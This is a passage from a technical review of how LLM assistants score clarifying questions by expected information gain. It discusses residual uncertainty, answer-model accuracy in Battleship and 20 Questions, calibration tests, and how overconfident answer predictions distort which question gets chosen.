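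If ε varies between questions, their ranking can reverse. Suppose the assistant has ten equally likely readings of "clean up this spreadsheet". It expects a yes to "Do you want a thorough clean-up?" under five of them, but a quarter of users give the opposite of the expected reply because people disagree about what counts as thorough. It expects a yes to "Should the two address columns be merged?" under only two readings, but hardly anyone misunderstands that question.

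| Question | Share answering yes (p) | Error rate (ε) | Score if replies are certain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want a thorough clean-up? | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Should the two address columns be merged? | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

An assistant that treats replies as certain will ask the vague question and learn less than a third as much as it would from the other question. The vague question would be better only if its error rate were below about 8 per cent.

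The formula also limits the error this assumption can cause. The true gain is at most h(ε) below the deterministic score and never above it. If no question has an error rate above 2 per cent, the scores are at most 0.14 bits too high, so the ranking of two questions can change only if their scores differ by no more than that.

In Battleship games between 42 people, Grand and colleagues found that players answered 92.5 per cent of 931 questions correctly. Their accuracy was roughly the same whether or not a question depended on earlier moves or conversation, which supports using one error rate for everybody. But the researchers had removed questions whose correct answer their annotators disagreed about, and people probably make the most errors on those. When language models answered, they were much less accurate on questions that depended on context, so a single rate suits them less well.

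### What the residual uncertainty measures

Before language models were used to simulate answers, robotics researchers argued for including the residual uncertainty. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) studied robots that learn how a person wants them to move. The robot shows the person two movements and asks which is better. Each hypothesis about the person's preferences is a set of weights on features of the movement.

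Suppose a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the right one. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would split the range most evenly. A correct answer would eliminate half of it, but people cannot tell the two speeds apart. Expected information gain accounts for this by subtracting the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the robot knew the right speed, which Bıyık and colleagues interpret as the person's own uncertainty when answering. Maximising expected information gain therefore favours questions that the person can answer confidently, without a separate measure of ease.

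Their answer likelihoods come from a standard formula for human choice, which applies softmax to how much the person values each movement. The person picks the better movement 95 per cent of the time if the values differ by 3, but only 52 per cent of the time if they differ by 0.1. The error rate therefore depends on the question, and rankings can reverse when it does.

The researchers compared information gain with *volume removal*, a popular method for choosing such questions. Volume removal gives its highest score to a question that shows the same movement twice, because each option then has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. Information gain gives that question zero. With two options, volume removal ranks questions exactly as reply entropy does, since both scores depend only on the overall probability of each reply and are highest when the two probabilities are equal. The comparison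 therefore also tests whether the residual uncertainty is worth including.

Fifteen people did two simulated tasks, and twelve did a task with a physical robot. They answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the system had learned from those questions. The groups were small. Bıyık and colleagues also acknowledge that the accuracy of the formula for human choice limits their approach.

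They also subtract a penalty from each question's score, and the robot stops asking when no question gains more than its penalty. Error rates therefore matter even if every question has the same one. Suppose the penalty for making the user answer is 0.3 bits. An evenly split question with an error rate of 25 per cent gains 0.19 bits, so the robot should not ask it. If the robot treats replies as certain, it scores the question at 1 bit and asks it anyway.

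A question that is easy to answer does not always have low residual uncertainty. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of an assistant that asks about ice cream to learn someone's taste in films. The person can answer easily, but knowing their taste in films would not help predict the answer, so the information gain is zero.

In another example from the paper, the assistant is trying to identify a celebrity and considers asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal. The reply entropy is 0.89 bits and the residual uncertainty is 0.88, so the gain is 0.01. Asking whether the person is European has a reply entropy of 0.97 bits but a residual uncertainty of only 0.17, so the gain is 0.80. (The figures are illustrative.) Reply entropy alone would rate the two questions almost equally. The celebrities presumably know which kind of metal they prefer, so the uncertainty is in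 the answer model. Residual uncertainty can therefore come from a question that is hard to answer, one that is irrelevant to the goal, or a gap in the model's knowledge. Lowering the score makes sense in all these cases because the assistant could not learn much from the reply.

### The comparison in BED-LLM

Choudhury and colleagues measured how much the residual uncertainty matters in 20 Questions by comparing BED-LLM's full score with two simpler ones. The reply-entropy version used the same predicted probabilities but did not subtract the residual uncertainty. The even-splitting version assigned one fixed reply to each hypothesis and chose the question that divided the hypotheses most evenly. All three versions filtered the hypotheses the same way. The table gives the percentage of targets identified, with averages calculated from the published results for all 18 combinations of model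 and target set.

| Model and targets | Full score | Reply entropy | Even splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large, celebrities | 91 | 68 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, celebrities | 84 | 59 | 56 |
| GPT-4o, animals | 93 | 88 | 83 |
| GPT-4o, things | 64 | 49 | 40 |
| Average of all 18 combinations | 71 | 58 | 55 |

The full score beat reply entropy in all 18 combinations, by 5 to 25 percentage points. Each success rate has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the smallest differences could be due to chance, but such a consistent advantage is unlikely to be. Reply entropy beat even splitting by only about 2 points on average. Predicting probabilities instead of single replies therefore helped little unless the calculation also subtracted the residual uncertainty.

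The advantage over reply entropy averaged about 20 points for celebrities and 10 for animals and things. This may be because many questions about a person's life have less clear-cut answers than questions about an animal's body, but the researchers did not test this.

The large differences in success between the full score and reply entropy also show that token probabilities, at least in these models, did not collapse completely onto a single reply. They still contained useful information about which questions had uncertain answers. If the collapse had been complete, the residual uncertainty would have been close to zero for every question, and both scores would have chosen the same questions.

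Choudhury and colleagues did not try even splitting in the film task, because it is unreasonable to assume that a paragraph about someone's tastes determines their answer to every question. Reply entropy led to no better recommendations than direct prompting. The full score beat direct prompting most clearly when a model from a different family played the user.

Subtracting the residual uncertainty requires no extra calls to the language model, because both parts of the score use the same table of answer likelihoods. With Qwen2.5-72B, the 100 animal games took about 2 minutes less with the full score than with even splitting, and 18 minutes less than with reply entropy.

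### Where certainty is reasonable

Direct prompting, which uses no scoring, identified 30 per cent of the targets on average, compared with 55 per cent for even splitting. Some of this difference comes from filtering hypotheses, which direct prompting doesn't do, but a crude score was enough to achieve more than half of the full system's improvement.

A simulated answer can be treated as certain when the hypotheses are computer programs. Kobalczyk and colleagues built a system that clarifies what a programmer wants a function to do. A language model writes candidate programs, which serve as the hypotheses, and a question can be a sample input for which the user must supply the correct output. For example, if the request is to remove duplicates from the list 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, the function could return 4, 3, 5, or it could drop every repeated number and return only 3. The system runs each candidate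 on the input and records the output, so no language model has to guess the reply. Running the same candidate again would give the same output.

The researchers tested this on two sets of programming problems. On the harder set, APPS, 87 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's programs passed the hidden tests after four questions chosen by score, compared with 75 per cent when the model simply wrote its own questions. On the easier set, HumanEval, both methods reached about 84 per cent.

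In these tests, however, a reference program supplied the user's replies, so the simulated user never made a mistake. A real programmer might work out the output incorrectly or might not have decided what the function should do with an unusual input. A candidate program determines the correct reply, but a person may not give it.

Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer incorrectly or say "I don't know", but they treat this as unpredictable noise and leave it out for simplicity. The error-rate formula shows that leaving out errors does not change which yes/no question scores highest if all the questions are equally prone to error. They also mention that another method could penalise questions whose answers are uncertain under a given hypothesis. Subtracting the residual uncertainty does this.

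They make the same assumption for questions in ordinary language, where it is harder to defend. In their version of 20 Questions, the answer model must label each candidate animal "Yes" or "No", but the model that plays the user may also reply "Pass" if the answer could be either. The system therefore ignores "Pass" when it scores questions. Suppose it asks whether the animal lives in groups, and this varies within many of the candidate species. Forced labels can make the question seem to split the candidates evenly when the likely reply is "Pass".

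The method still worked better than direct prompting. The researchers scored each game from 0 to 10 by how highly the guessing model ranked the hidden animal. After ten questions, GPT-4o-mini averaged 6.8 with even splitting and 5.5 without it.

Fixed labels can also reduce the number of model calls. Kobalczyk and colleagues' prompt lists all 20 candidate animals and asks for 20 labels at once, so five questions need only five calls. Predicting a separate probability for each question-animal pair would take 100. The full score requires no extra calls only if the system has already computed the probabilities. As a compromise, the scoring in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* converts labels into probabilities that leave some chance of the other replies.

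## How accurate and consistent are the simulated answers?

Every score described so far depends on a table of answer likelihoods that a language model fills in. The model can make four main kinds of mistake. They have different causes, so a test that finds one can miss the others.

### Four ways a prediction can be wrong

A simulated answer can be factually wrong about the hypothesis. In Battleship, where each hypothesis is a complete board, a model may answer no to "Does E7 have a part of a ship?" for a board that has a ship there. In 20 Questions, it may be wrong about where an animal lives.

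**Inconsistency.** A model simulating one user might give yes a probability of 0.95 for "Should any rows be removed?" and 0.75 for "Do you want to get rid of any rows?", although the questions mean the same thing. Even identical prompts can produce different numbers if the model writes its probabilities as text. Sometimes the inconsistency comes from the description of the hypothesis. Grand and colleagues also tested their methods on the board game Guess Who?, using 100 invented characters. The record for one character, Elena, lists a scarf as her only accessory but her eyewear style as "round". A model could reasonably answer no to "Does she wear glasses?" and yes to "Is her eyewear round?"

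The simulated probabilities can be too extreme. A model may pick the right reply but give it a probability of 0.99 when only 85 per cent of users with that goal would choose it. The collapsed token probabilities described earlier are an extreme case. Models can also make the opposite mistake. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) cites many studies that found language models strongly overconfident or underconfident.

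A model may invent an answer to a question that does not apply. For example, if it is asked "What is the dog eating?" about a photograph with no dog, it may name a food instead of replying that there is no dog. Linguists call the question's assumption that there is a dog a *presupposition*.

### Reading a Battleship board

Grand and colleagues measured factual errors directly in a study of Battleship. People played 126 games on boards of 64 squares with four hidden ships. One player, the Captain, could ask up to 15 questions and fire up to 40 shots, and the other, the Spotter, answered the questions. An answer model has the same job as the Spotter, except that it must answer for every board the Captain considers possible.

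The researchers classed 546 of the 931 questions as simple because they can be answered from the board alone. The other 385 were classed as complex. Some of these depend on the conversation ("Is it longer than 3 tiles?") or on earlier shots ("Should I keep firing up?"). Others are vague ("Is there a ship near the center?") or have two possible readings.

Fifteen language models then answered the same questions. When they answered directly, GPT-4o-mini was right 52.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. OpenAI's o3 was right 92.8 per cent of the time, about the same as the human players.

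The researchers also had each model write a short Python program for the question, then ran the program on the board. For "Does E7 have a part of a ship?", the program converts E7 into a row and a column and checks whether that square contains a ship. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for direct answers and for programs that the models wrote after reasoning step by step.

| Who answered | Simple, direct | Complex, direct | Simple, program | Complex, program |
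|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.8 | 91.9 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.8 | 52.2 | 90.5 | 71.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 68.0 | 54.0 | 86.4 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 72.8 | 60.4 | 95.3 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.3 | 83.3 | 97.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.0 | 85.9 | 98.0 | 88.2 |
| o3 | 96.6 | 87.4 | 95.3 | 85.6 |

Averaged over all 15 models, step-by-step reasoning alone raised accuracy by 6 percentage points, programs alone by 13, and the two together by 15. Most of the improvement came from models that were poor at reading the board. GPT-5 gained less than 2 points overall, and o3 lost 1. The 15-point average includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gained 27 points mainly because more of its outputs followed the required format. Without that model, the average gain is about 14 points.

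Some of the improvement may also have come from the instructions. The prompt for writing programs explained that an answer can depend on which ships the Captain has already found, and told the model to give the Captain useful information. The prompt for direct answers did not include this advice.

All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. The best of them already answered about 97 per cent of simple questions correctly without a program, so newer models probably make few errors in reading a board. On complex questions, even the best accuracy by any model with any method, 90.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 with programs, was slightly below that of the human players.

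### What a program can get wrong

Running a program removes two of the four faults: it doesn't misread the board, and it gives the same answer every time. It also saves model calls, because one program can answer the question for every board under consideration. Battleship has roughly a billion valid boards, so calling the model separately for each would be impractical, and even a sample would take many calls.

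But the model can still translate a question into the wrong program. One Captain asked, "any parts of an undiscovered boat in Row e?" The sample program that Grand and colleagues print for this question searches column 5 instead. Another Captain asked whether there were any horizontal ships left, and then, "is it in either row c or e?" The program for the second question just checks again whether any horizontal ships remain, without looking at rows C and E.

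Errors like these affect the whole table. A model that answers separately for each board may misread only some boards, but a faulty program answers the wrong question for all of them, and the results look perfectly consistent.

A model that agrees with the annotators counts as accurate, but on vague questions it can still mispredict a player's reply. For example, one Captain asked, "Is red close to green?" The sample program returns yes only if the two ships touch, which is one possible meaning of "close". The annotators all thought the correct answer was yes, but the human Spotter had said no. Over the 49 vague questions, people agreed with the annotators 82 per cent of the time and GPT-5's programs did so 90 per cent of the time. Higher agreement isn't necessarily an advantage for an answer model, because its task is to predict what people say.

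People did better, however, on questions that depended on the conversation, answering 96 per cent correctly compared with 88 per cent for GPT-5's programs. An assistant can avoid many of these errors by writing questions that make sense on their own, such as "Is the red ship longer than 3 tiles?"

### What accurate answers made possible

Grand and colleagues also had language models play the Captain, with GPT-5 as the Spotter, answering questions by reasoning and writing programs. GPT-5 had answered 94 per cent of the 931 questions correctly this way, but they cautiously assumed an error rate of 10 per cent. At that rate, a yes/no question can yield at most 0.53 bits of information.

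Llama-4-Scout's own questions gained 0.24 bits of information on average, and 18.5 per cent of them gained nothing. When a program scored several of the model's questions and picked the best one, the average rose to 0.47 bits and useless questions almost disappeared. But the model's targeting score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards hitting ships without wasting shots, rose only from 0.37 to 0.39. The model still chose its own shots, and it made poor use of the better answers.

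In another version, a program used the replies to update the probabilities of the possible boards and fired at the square most likely to contain a ship. The score was 0.69 with the model's own questions and 0.74 with the selected ones, compared with an average of 0.62 for people. Much of this improvement came from better shooting, since a program that fired at the most probable square without asking any questions scored 0.61. But selecting better questions helped Llama-4-Scout about twice as much when a program also interpreted the replies, while the benefit for GPT-4o was small either way.

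### Does the conversation help?

The Battleship results suggest that an answer model needs to see the conversation, at least when people write the questions. BED-LLM's assistant writes its own questions, and in the test described earlier, Choudhury and colleagues usually got better results when the answer model didn't see the conversation. The only exceptions were Llama models guessing animals, which did slightly better with it.

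Differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, but the 14-point drop in guessing celebrities with Qwen2.5-72B is more than twice its standard error. However, the test measured how often the whole system found the target, not how often the simulated answers were right. BED-LLM uses the same answer likelihoods to score questions and to discard hypotheses, and the history could have harmed either step.

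The two studies are compatible if the assistant puts any necessary context into the question. If it asks "Was this person born in France?" instead of "Was he born there?", for example, the answer model can work from the hypothesis and the question alone, without the history.

### Questions about things that are not there

A clear question can still assume something false. *Asking More Informative Questions for Grounded Retrieval* (Keh, Chiu and Fried, 2023) studied this problem in a game where the system questions a player who knows which of ten photographs is the target, and tries to identify it. GPT-4 turned captions into open questions such as "What color is the hat?", and ViLT, a visual question-answering model, predicted the reply for each photograph. ViLT had been trained on questions that always had an answer, and it would confidently describe things that were not in the picture.

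In one game, all the photographs showed food, and the system asked, "What is next to the knife?" The target photograph contained no knife, but BLIP, a separate model that simulated the user, answered "cake." The system took this as evidence for another photograph and guessed wrong. Here both the answer model and the simulated user were prone to answering questions about objects that weren't in the photograph.

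To solve this, the researchers check whether a question fits a photograph before predicting its answer. A program extracts the question's nouns and turns each into a yes/no question, such as "Is there a knife?" ViLT answers these for every photograph, and the average probability of yes is the original question's *relevance* to that photograph. The program multiplies the probability of each ordinary reply by the relevance. The user can also reply "No Answer", which has a probability equal to the average probability of no.

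Suppose two photographs are equally likely and neither contains a knife. Asked about the knife, the answer model invents "cake" with probability 0.9 and "plate" with probability 0.1 for the first photograph, and the reverse for the second. The question seems to distinguish the photographs well and scores 0.53 bits. If the relevance check gives both photographs a relevance of 0.1, "No Answer" has a probability of 0.9 for each, and the score falls to 0.05 bits.

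The check can also raise a score. Suppose one photograph has a knife next to a cake and the other has a cake but no knife. Without the check, "cake" is the likely reply for both, so the question seems nearly worthless. With the check, "cake" points to the first photograph and "No Answer" to the second. This works only if the probability removed from the ordinary replies goes to "No Answer". Rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 again would cancel out the relevance.

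Keh and colleagues tested the check in games where BLIP played the user. The table gives the share of targets identified and the average number of questions. In the "similar" sets, all the photographs had the same main subject.

| Photographs | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| 10, chosen at random | 95%, 1.4 questions | 93%, 1.6 questions |
| 10, similar | 81%, 2.7 questions | 83%, 2.5 questions |
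| 100, similar | 73%, 9.6 questions | 83%, 3.8 questions |

With ten photographs, the differences in accuracy are too small to mean much, since each figure comes from 80 games. With 100 photographs, the check cut the number of questions by more than half. But each version had only 30 games, so the 10-point difference in accuracy is uncertain. The explanation is still plausible, because longer games give errors more chances to accumulate.

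The check worked best when it covered both uses of the simulated answers, choosing questions and interpreting replies. On ten similar photographs, accuracy was 83 per cent with the check on both, 81 per cent with no check, and 72 per cent with the check only on choosing questions. Using it only to interpret replies kept accuracy at 83 per cent but lengthened the average game to 3.5 questions.

The researchers also ran games with people, who had a "No Answer" button. The full system identified 83 per cent of targets among random photographs and 73 per cent among similar ones. A system limited to yes/no questions identified 73 and 68 per cent and needed more questions. The results support combining open questions with the check, but they do not isolate the check's effect, because no one played the version with open questions and no check.

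The spreadsheet assistant could similarly test whether "Which of the two date columns is correct?" makes sense for a file before predicting the reply. A program can do this by counting the date columns. Questions that presuppose something about the user, such as "Which colleague will use this?", are harder to check because the hypothesis may not specify whether any colleague will.

### Testing an answer model

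The easiest way to test consistency is to repeat a prompt, but differing replies may only reflect real uncertainty about the user. If a model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2, two sampled replies should agree only 68 per cent of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The probabilities themselves should stay the same, so a tester can read or estimate the probability of "yes" several times and report how widely it varies.

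A tester can write several paraphrases of each question and compare the predictions under the same hypothesis to see whether the probability depends on wording that should not matter. The tester should first check that the paraphrases mean the same thing, because small changes can alter the meaning. For example, a user could reasonably give different answers to "Should any rows be removed?" and "Should any rows be hidden?"

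A question and its negation provide another check. If one of the two must be true and the only replies are yes and no, then

p(yes | h, q) + p(yes | h, not q) = 1

Suppose the probability of yes is 0.95 for "Should any rows be removed?" and 0.30 for "Should every row be kept?" The two should sum to 1 but sum to 1.25, so the model's yes probabilities are too high by a total of 0.25. This test does not work for questions with a false presupposition, or when "it depends" is a sensible reply. It also can't detect a model that is consistently wrong. A model that gives every yes a probability of 0.5 would pass, although its predictions would be useless for choosing a question.

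Calibration requires known answers. The tester groups predictions with similar probabilities and compares each group's average with how often the predicted reply occurred. If users said yes in only 80 of 100 cases where the model gave yes a probability of about 0.95, the gap for that group is 0.15. A common summary, the *expected calibration error*, averages these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each group:

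ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average prediction in b − observed frequency in b|

The sum runs over the groups b, n_b is the number of predictions in a group, and n is the total number of predictions.

GPT-5 answered 92.4 per cent of the Battleship questions correctly without a program, with 97.0 per cent accuracy on simple questions and 85.9 per cent on complex ones. An assistant with the same accuracy that assigned a probability of 0.924 to every answer would look perfectly calibrated overall, but it would be underconfident on simple questions and overconfident on complex ones. Testers should therefore measure calibration separately for each type of question, especially because expected information gain is used to compare questions of different types.

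The known answers must also be the kind of answer the model is supposed to predict. A reference book can settle whether a penguin can fly, but the tester needs replies from people to find out how many of them, when thinking of a penguin, would say yes to "Does it live somewhere cold?"

### Averaging over wordings

If the wording of a question changes the prediction, a program can average over several wordings. For example, three paraphrases with yes probabilities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 average to 0.85, which depends less on any one choice of words. The program can also include a negated version of the question. In the earlier example, a probability of 0.30 for "Should every row be kept?" implies 0.70 for removing some rows. Averaging 0.70 with the direct prediction of 0.95 gives 0.825 and cancels any bias towards yes that affects both questions equally.

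Averaging does not remove errors that all the wordings have in common. Suppose a prediction has a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.10 and a separate error from the wording with a standard deviation of 0.15. The total error from one wording has a standard deviation of 0.18. With k wordings, it is

√(0.10² + 0.15² / k)

Five wordings reduce the error to 0.12, but no number of wordings can bring it below 0.10. If the model is wrong about a fact concerning the hypothesis, it will probably be wrong in every version. Five wordings also require five times as many predictions, which would be 1,125 per turn for BED-LLM's 225 pairs of hypotheses and questions.

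Averaging versions of a question that are not quite equivalent can also distort the estimate, because the user sees only one of them. If that version is clear and another is confusing, the average will make the clear one seem less informative than it is.

### Prediction sets in place of probabilities

Chan and colleagues address badly calibrated probabilities with *conformal prediction*. This statistical method produces a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90 per cent. It works despite the poor calibration if the designer has examples with known answers that are similar to the cases the system will handle.

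Suppose a system is trying to identify one of 20 animals. The designer collects 100 example games, each with some questions, their replies and the true animal, and records the probability the model gave the true animal in each. The designer then finds a threshold that about 90 of these probabilities exceed. In a new game, the prediction set contains every animal whose probability is above the threshold. If the model is often confident about the wrong animal, the threshold will be low and the sets will be large.

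The system, C-IP, scores a question by simulating replies and measuring the average size of the resulting sets. It asks the question that is expected to leave the fewest animals. The justification is an upper limit on the entropy that remains after the reply:

H(h | r) < λ + (1 − α′) log₂(average set size)

λ depends on the number of animals, the number of examples and the chosen coverage, but not on the question. α′ is the permitted error rate minus 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of examples. For 20 animals, 100 examples and 90 per cent coverage, λ is about 1.04 bits. The limit is therefore loose, because even if the average set contained a single animal, it would still be more than one bit. The question with the lowest limit may not be the one that leaves the least entropy, so the method needs experimental support.

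Chan and colleagues tested C-IP, which estimates uncertainty from set sizes, on 20 Questions with 20 animals and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Each reply should have reduced the uncertainty. C-IP's estimate generally fell as the game went on, but the entropy calculated from the model's raw probabilities stayed roughly flat. When the system wrote its own questions, C-IP identified 83 per cent of the animals from free-text replies and 37 per cent from yes/no replies, compared with 65 and 31 per cent for a version that used raw probabilities. A method that used raw probabilities but planned several questions ahead identified 57 per cent from yes/no replies, so C-IP's better calibration did not make up for its lack of planning.

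The researchers also tested C-IP on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, with one model acting as the doctor and another as the patient. It outperformed raw probabilities in internal medicine and paediatrics but not in neurology. They had only 36 neurology cases for calibration, and the prediction sets contained the correct answer less often than intended. They built the doctor's list of questions from the facts in each patient's record so that the patient could answer them, but a real doctor would not know in advance which facts were available.

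The coverage is also an average over many conversations of the same length, so the set may be right less than 90 per cent of the time after a particular series of replies. A separate guarantee for each possible conversation would require far too many examples. Choudhury and colleagues note that the method also needs calibration data and a fixed list of possible answers, so it would not work for their open-ended version of 20 Questions.

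C-IP's prediction sets contain hypotheses, such as animals or diagnoses. They help when the model misjudges which hypothesis is most likely after a reply, but they don't correct the simulated reply. A designer could build sets of likely replies in the same way, but would need examples of how people with known goals answered questions. The designer could also use these examples to adjust the answer likelihoods directly.

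## How do errors in the simulated answers change which question is asked?

An assistant that scores ten questions asks only the one with the highest score, so it still chooses correctly if every score is wrong but the best question ranks first. If the answer model overestimates how informative every question is by 0.2 bits, the assistant may ask a question when it should have stopped, but it picks the same question. The ranking also stays the same when every yes/no question has the same error rate. It can change when the answer model is more wrong about some questions than others.

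Suppose the spreadsheet's owner is equally likely to want duplicates removed or the formatting fixed, and the assistant is choosing between two questions. For "Should any rows be removed?", the model correctly predicts that 95 per cent of users who want duplicates removed will say yes, as will 5 per cent of those who want the formatting fixed. For "Is the spreadsheet too long?", it predicts 99 per cent and 1 per cent. In fact, only 70 per cent of the first group say yes, because some of them have short files, and 30 per cent of the second group say yes.

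| Question | Predicted gain | Most obtainable | Gain after updating with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should any rows be removed? | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Is the spreadsheet too long? | 0.92 | 0.12 | −1.00 |

The assistant asks about length. This choice loses 0.59 bits, because even a perfect update would gain only 0.12 bits from the reply. The assistant then uses the same wrong probabilities to interpret the reply, which loses another 1.12 bits and leaves it worse off than if it had asked nothing.

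### What a reply is really worth

The last column of the table requires a measure of gain that does not rely on the answer model being right. Let p(r | h) be the probability that people with goal h give reply r, and m(r | h) the answer model's probability for the same reply. The question is fixed, so the notation leaves it out. Assume that the prior p(h) is correct. After a reply, the assistant gives each hypothesis the probability

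m(h | r) = p(h) × m(r | h) / m(r)

If h is the user's real goal, the gain is log₂ [m(h | r) / p(h)]. It is 1 bit if the probability of the real goal doubles and −1 bit if it halves. With a correct answer model, the average of this quantity is the expected information gain. With an incorrect one, the average over real users and their real replies is

G = Σ p(h) p(r | h) log₂ [m(r | h) / m(r)]

The sum runs over every pairing of a hypothesis with a reply. Multiplying and dividing the ratio inside the logarithm by p(r | h) / p(r) splits the sum into three parts:

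G = I − Σ p(h) D(p(r | h) ‖ m(r | h)) + D(p(r) ‖ m(r))

Here I is the mutual information calculated from people's true probabilities. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(p ‖ m) = Σ p(r) log₂ [p(r) / m(r)]

It is zero if the two sets are the same and positive otherwise. The middle term of G is therefore a penalty for mispredicting the replies under each hypothesis. The last term offsets part of this penalty, because an error that affects all hypotheses alike can do little harm. Suppose the model gives yes a probability of 0.9 under both hypotheses, but both groups actually say yes half the time. The model is badly wrong, but the reply leaves the assistant's probabilities unchanged, so the two terms cancel and the gain is zero, which is the most the question could provide.

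To see that G never exceeds I, consider the divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities of whole hypothesis–reply pairs. The prior is the same in both, so this divergence equals the sum in the middle term. It also equals the divergence between the overall reply probabilities plus the average divergence between the true and the predicted posteriors. Substituting the second expression for the first gives

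G = I − Σ p(r) D(p(h | r) ‖ m(h | r))

A divergence is never negative, so G is at most I. The two are equal only if the assistant updates correctly on every reply that can occur. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) start from the same principle in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*. They score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, and no forecast made after an experiment scores better on average than the true posterior.

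There is no corresponding lower limit. In the question about length, a yes has an overall probability of 0.5 both in reality and in the model, so the last term of the formula is zero. The mutual information is 0.12 bits. The penalty is the same for both hypotheses:

0.7 log₂ (0.7 / 0.99) + 0.3 log₂ (0.3 / 0.01) = 1.12

In 70 per cent of conversations, the probability of the user's real goal rises from 0.5 to 0.99, a gain of 0.99 bits. In the other 30 per cent, it falls to 0.01, a loss of 5.64 bits. The average gain is therefore −1.00 bit.

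The assistant's own records do not show the loss. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.08 whichever reply arrives, so it records a gain of 0.92 bits every time. Abdulsamad and colleagues saw this problem in simulated experiments where the data did not follow the assumed model. The standard method appeared to learn more than a cautious alternative, but only because it measured its progress using its own incorrect assumptions. The ranges it gave for the unknown quantities contained the true values much less often than they should have.

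For an assistant designed to minimise entropy, Choudhury and colleagues define the ideal question as the one that leaves the least entropy on average when real people reply. The average uses the true reply probabilities, but the entropy is calculated from the assistant's updated beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. By this definition, the question about length is better than the question about rows because it leaves 0.08 bits instead of 0.29, but lower entropy is desirable only if the assistant's confidence is justified.

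### Why overconfidence costs more than vagueness

In the next table, 70 and 30 per cent of real users still say yes to the question about length, and only the model's predictions change.

| Model's probability of yes, duplicates / formatting | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
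| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.53 | −0.10 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.92 | −1.00 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.99 | −1.99 |

A model that is too vague wastes some of the information in the reply, and at worst gains nothing from it. An overconfident model can lose any amount, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit as the probability approaches zero. Each time the model's probability for the unexpected reply falls by a factor of ten, the loss on that reply grows by another 3.3 bits. Since 30 per cent of users give that reply, the average loss grows by about one bit.

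Vague predictions are safe only if they lean in the right direction. A model that predicted 30 and 70 per cent, the reverse of the truth, would lose 0.37 bits even though neither probability is extreme.

Vague predictions lower a question's score, so the assistant tends to skip it and ask one whose answers it can predict better. Overconfident predictions raise the score, which makes the assistant more likely to ask the questions whose answers it will misinterpret.

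### Errors from small samples

Even a perfect answer model gives imperfect scores if the program queries it too few times. One source of error is the number of hypotheses, which limits how high a question can score. With N equally likely hypotheses, the limit is log₂ N bits, their total entropy, so 15 hypotheses allow at most 3.9 bits. This doesn't affect yes/no questions, which can never gain more than 1 bit, but two open questions with true gains of 4 and 6 bits could both score 3.9.

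A small sample of hypotheses also lowers scores that are well below the ceiling. If exactly half of all possible goals imply a yes, the question is worth 1 bit. But a random sample of 15 goals cannot split evenly and will often split 9 to 6 or more unevenly, so the average score is about 0.95 bits.

Sampling too few replies causes the opposite error and makes a question look more informative than it is, as happened when the assistant drew one reply per hypothesis to "Should it look professional?" A small sample makes the replies under each hypothesis look more predictable than they are, so the program subtracts too little residual uncertainty. Drawing more replies shrinks the error. If every user is equally likely to say yes or no, whatever their goal, the question should score zero. With 15 hypotheses, it scores on average about 0.95 bits from one reply per hypothesis, 0.16 from five and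 0.03 from 20.

This second error affects the ranking because it favours vague questions over clear ones. If a question is clear enough that each hypothesis allows only one reply, even one sample per hypothesis gives the right probabilities, so the question's score is not inflated. Reading the token probabilities directly avoids the error.

The stable ranking that Choudhury and colleagues found with 10 and with 85 hypotheses is encouraging, but it comes from one turn of one game. The comparison also tests only sampling error, because the same answer model supplied the replies throughout and adding hypotheses would not correct its mistakes about a question.

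### Picking the highest of many uncertain scores

Choosing the question with the highest score adds another error, because that question usually ranks first partly by luck. Suppose 15 questions would each yield exactly 0.4 bits, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. The individual scores are right on average, but the highest score averages 0.57 bits. With 100 questions, it averages 0.65 bits. Decision analysts call this overestimate the *optimiser's curse*.

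The curse doesn't harm the choice in this example, because the questions are equally good, but it does harm the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one clear question gains 0.5 bits and its score is exact, while 14 vague questions gain 0.2 bits each and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 62 per cent of the time, at least one vague question will score above 0.5, and the assistant will ask a vague question instead of the clear one. Generating more candidate questions can therefore make the choice worse if the model predicts the replies to most of the extra ones badly.

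Abdulsamad and colleagues measured this kind of loss in two statistical problems where they could calculate the best design exactly. The first problem was how to divide 100 people between two groups. The simple method scored every possible division with a noisy estimate and took the highest. The second was how to choose ten settings of a regression experiment, and the simple method repeatedly adjusted the settings in the direction that raised the noisy score. The alternative method searched for a probability distribution over designs, with a penalty for moving far from an even spread, so that a single score that was too high by chance had less influence.

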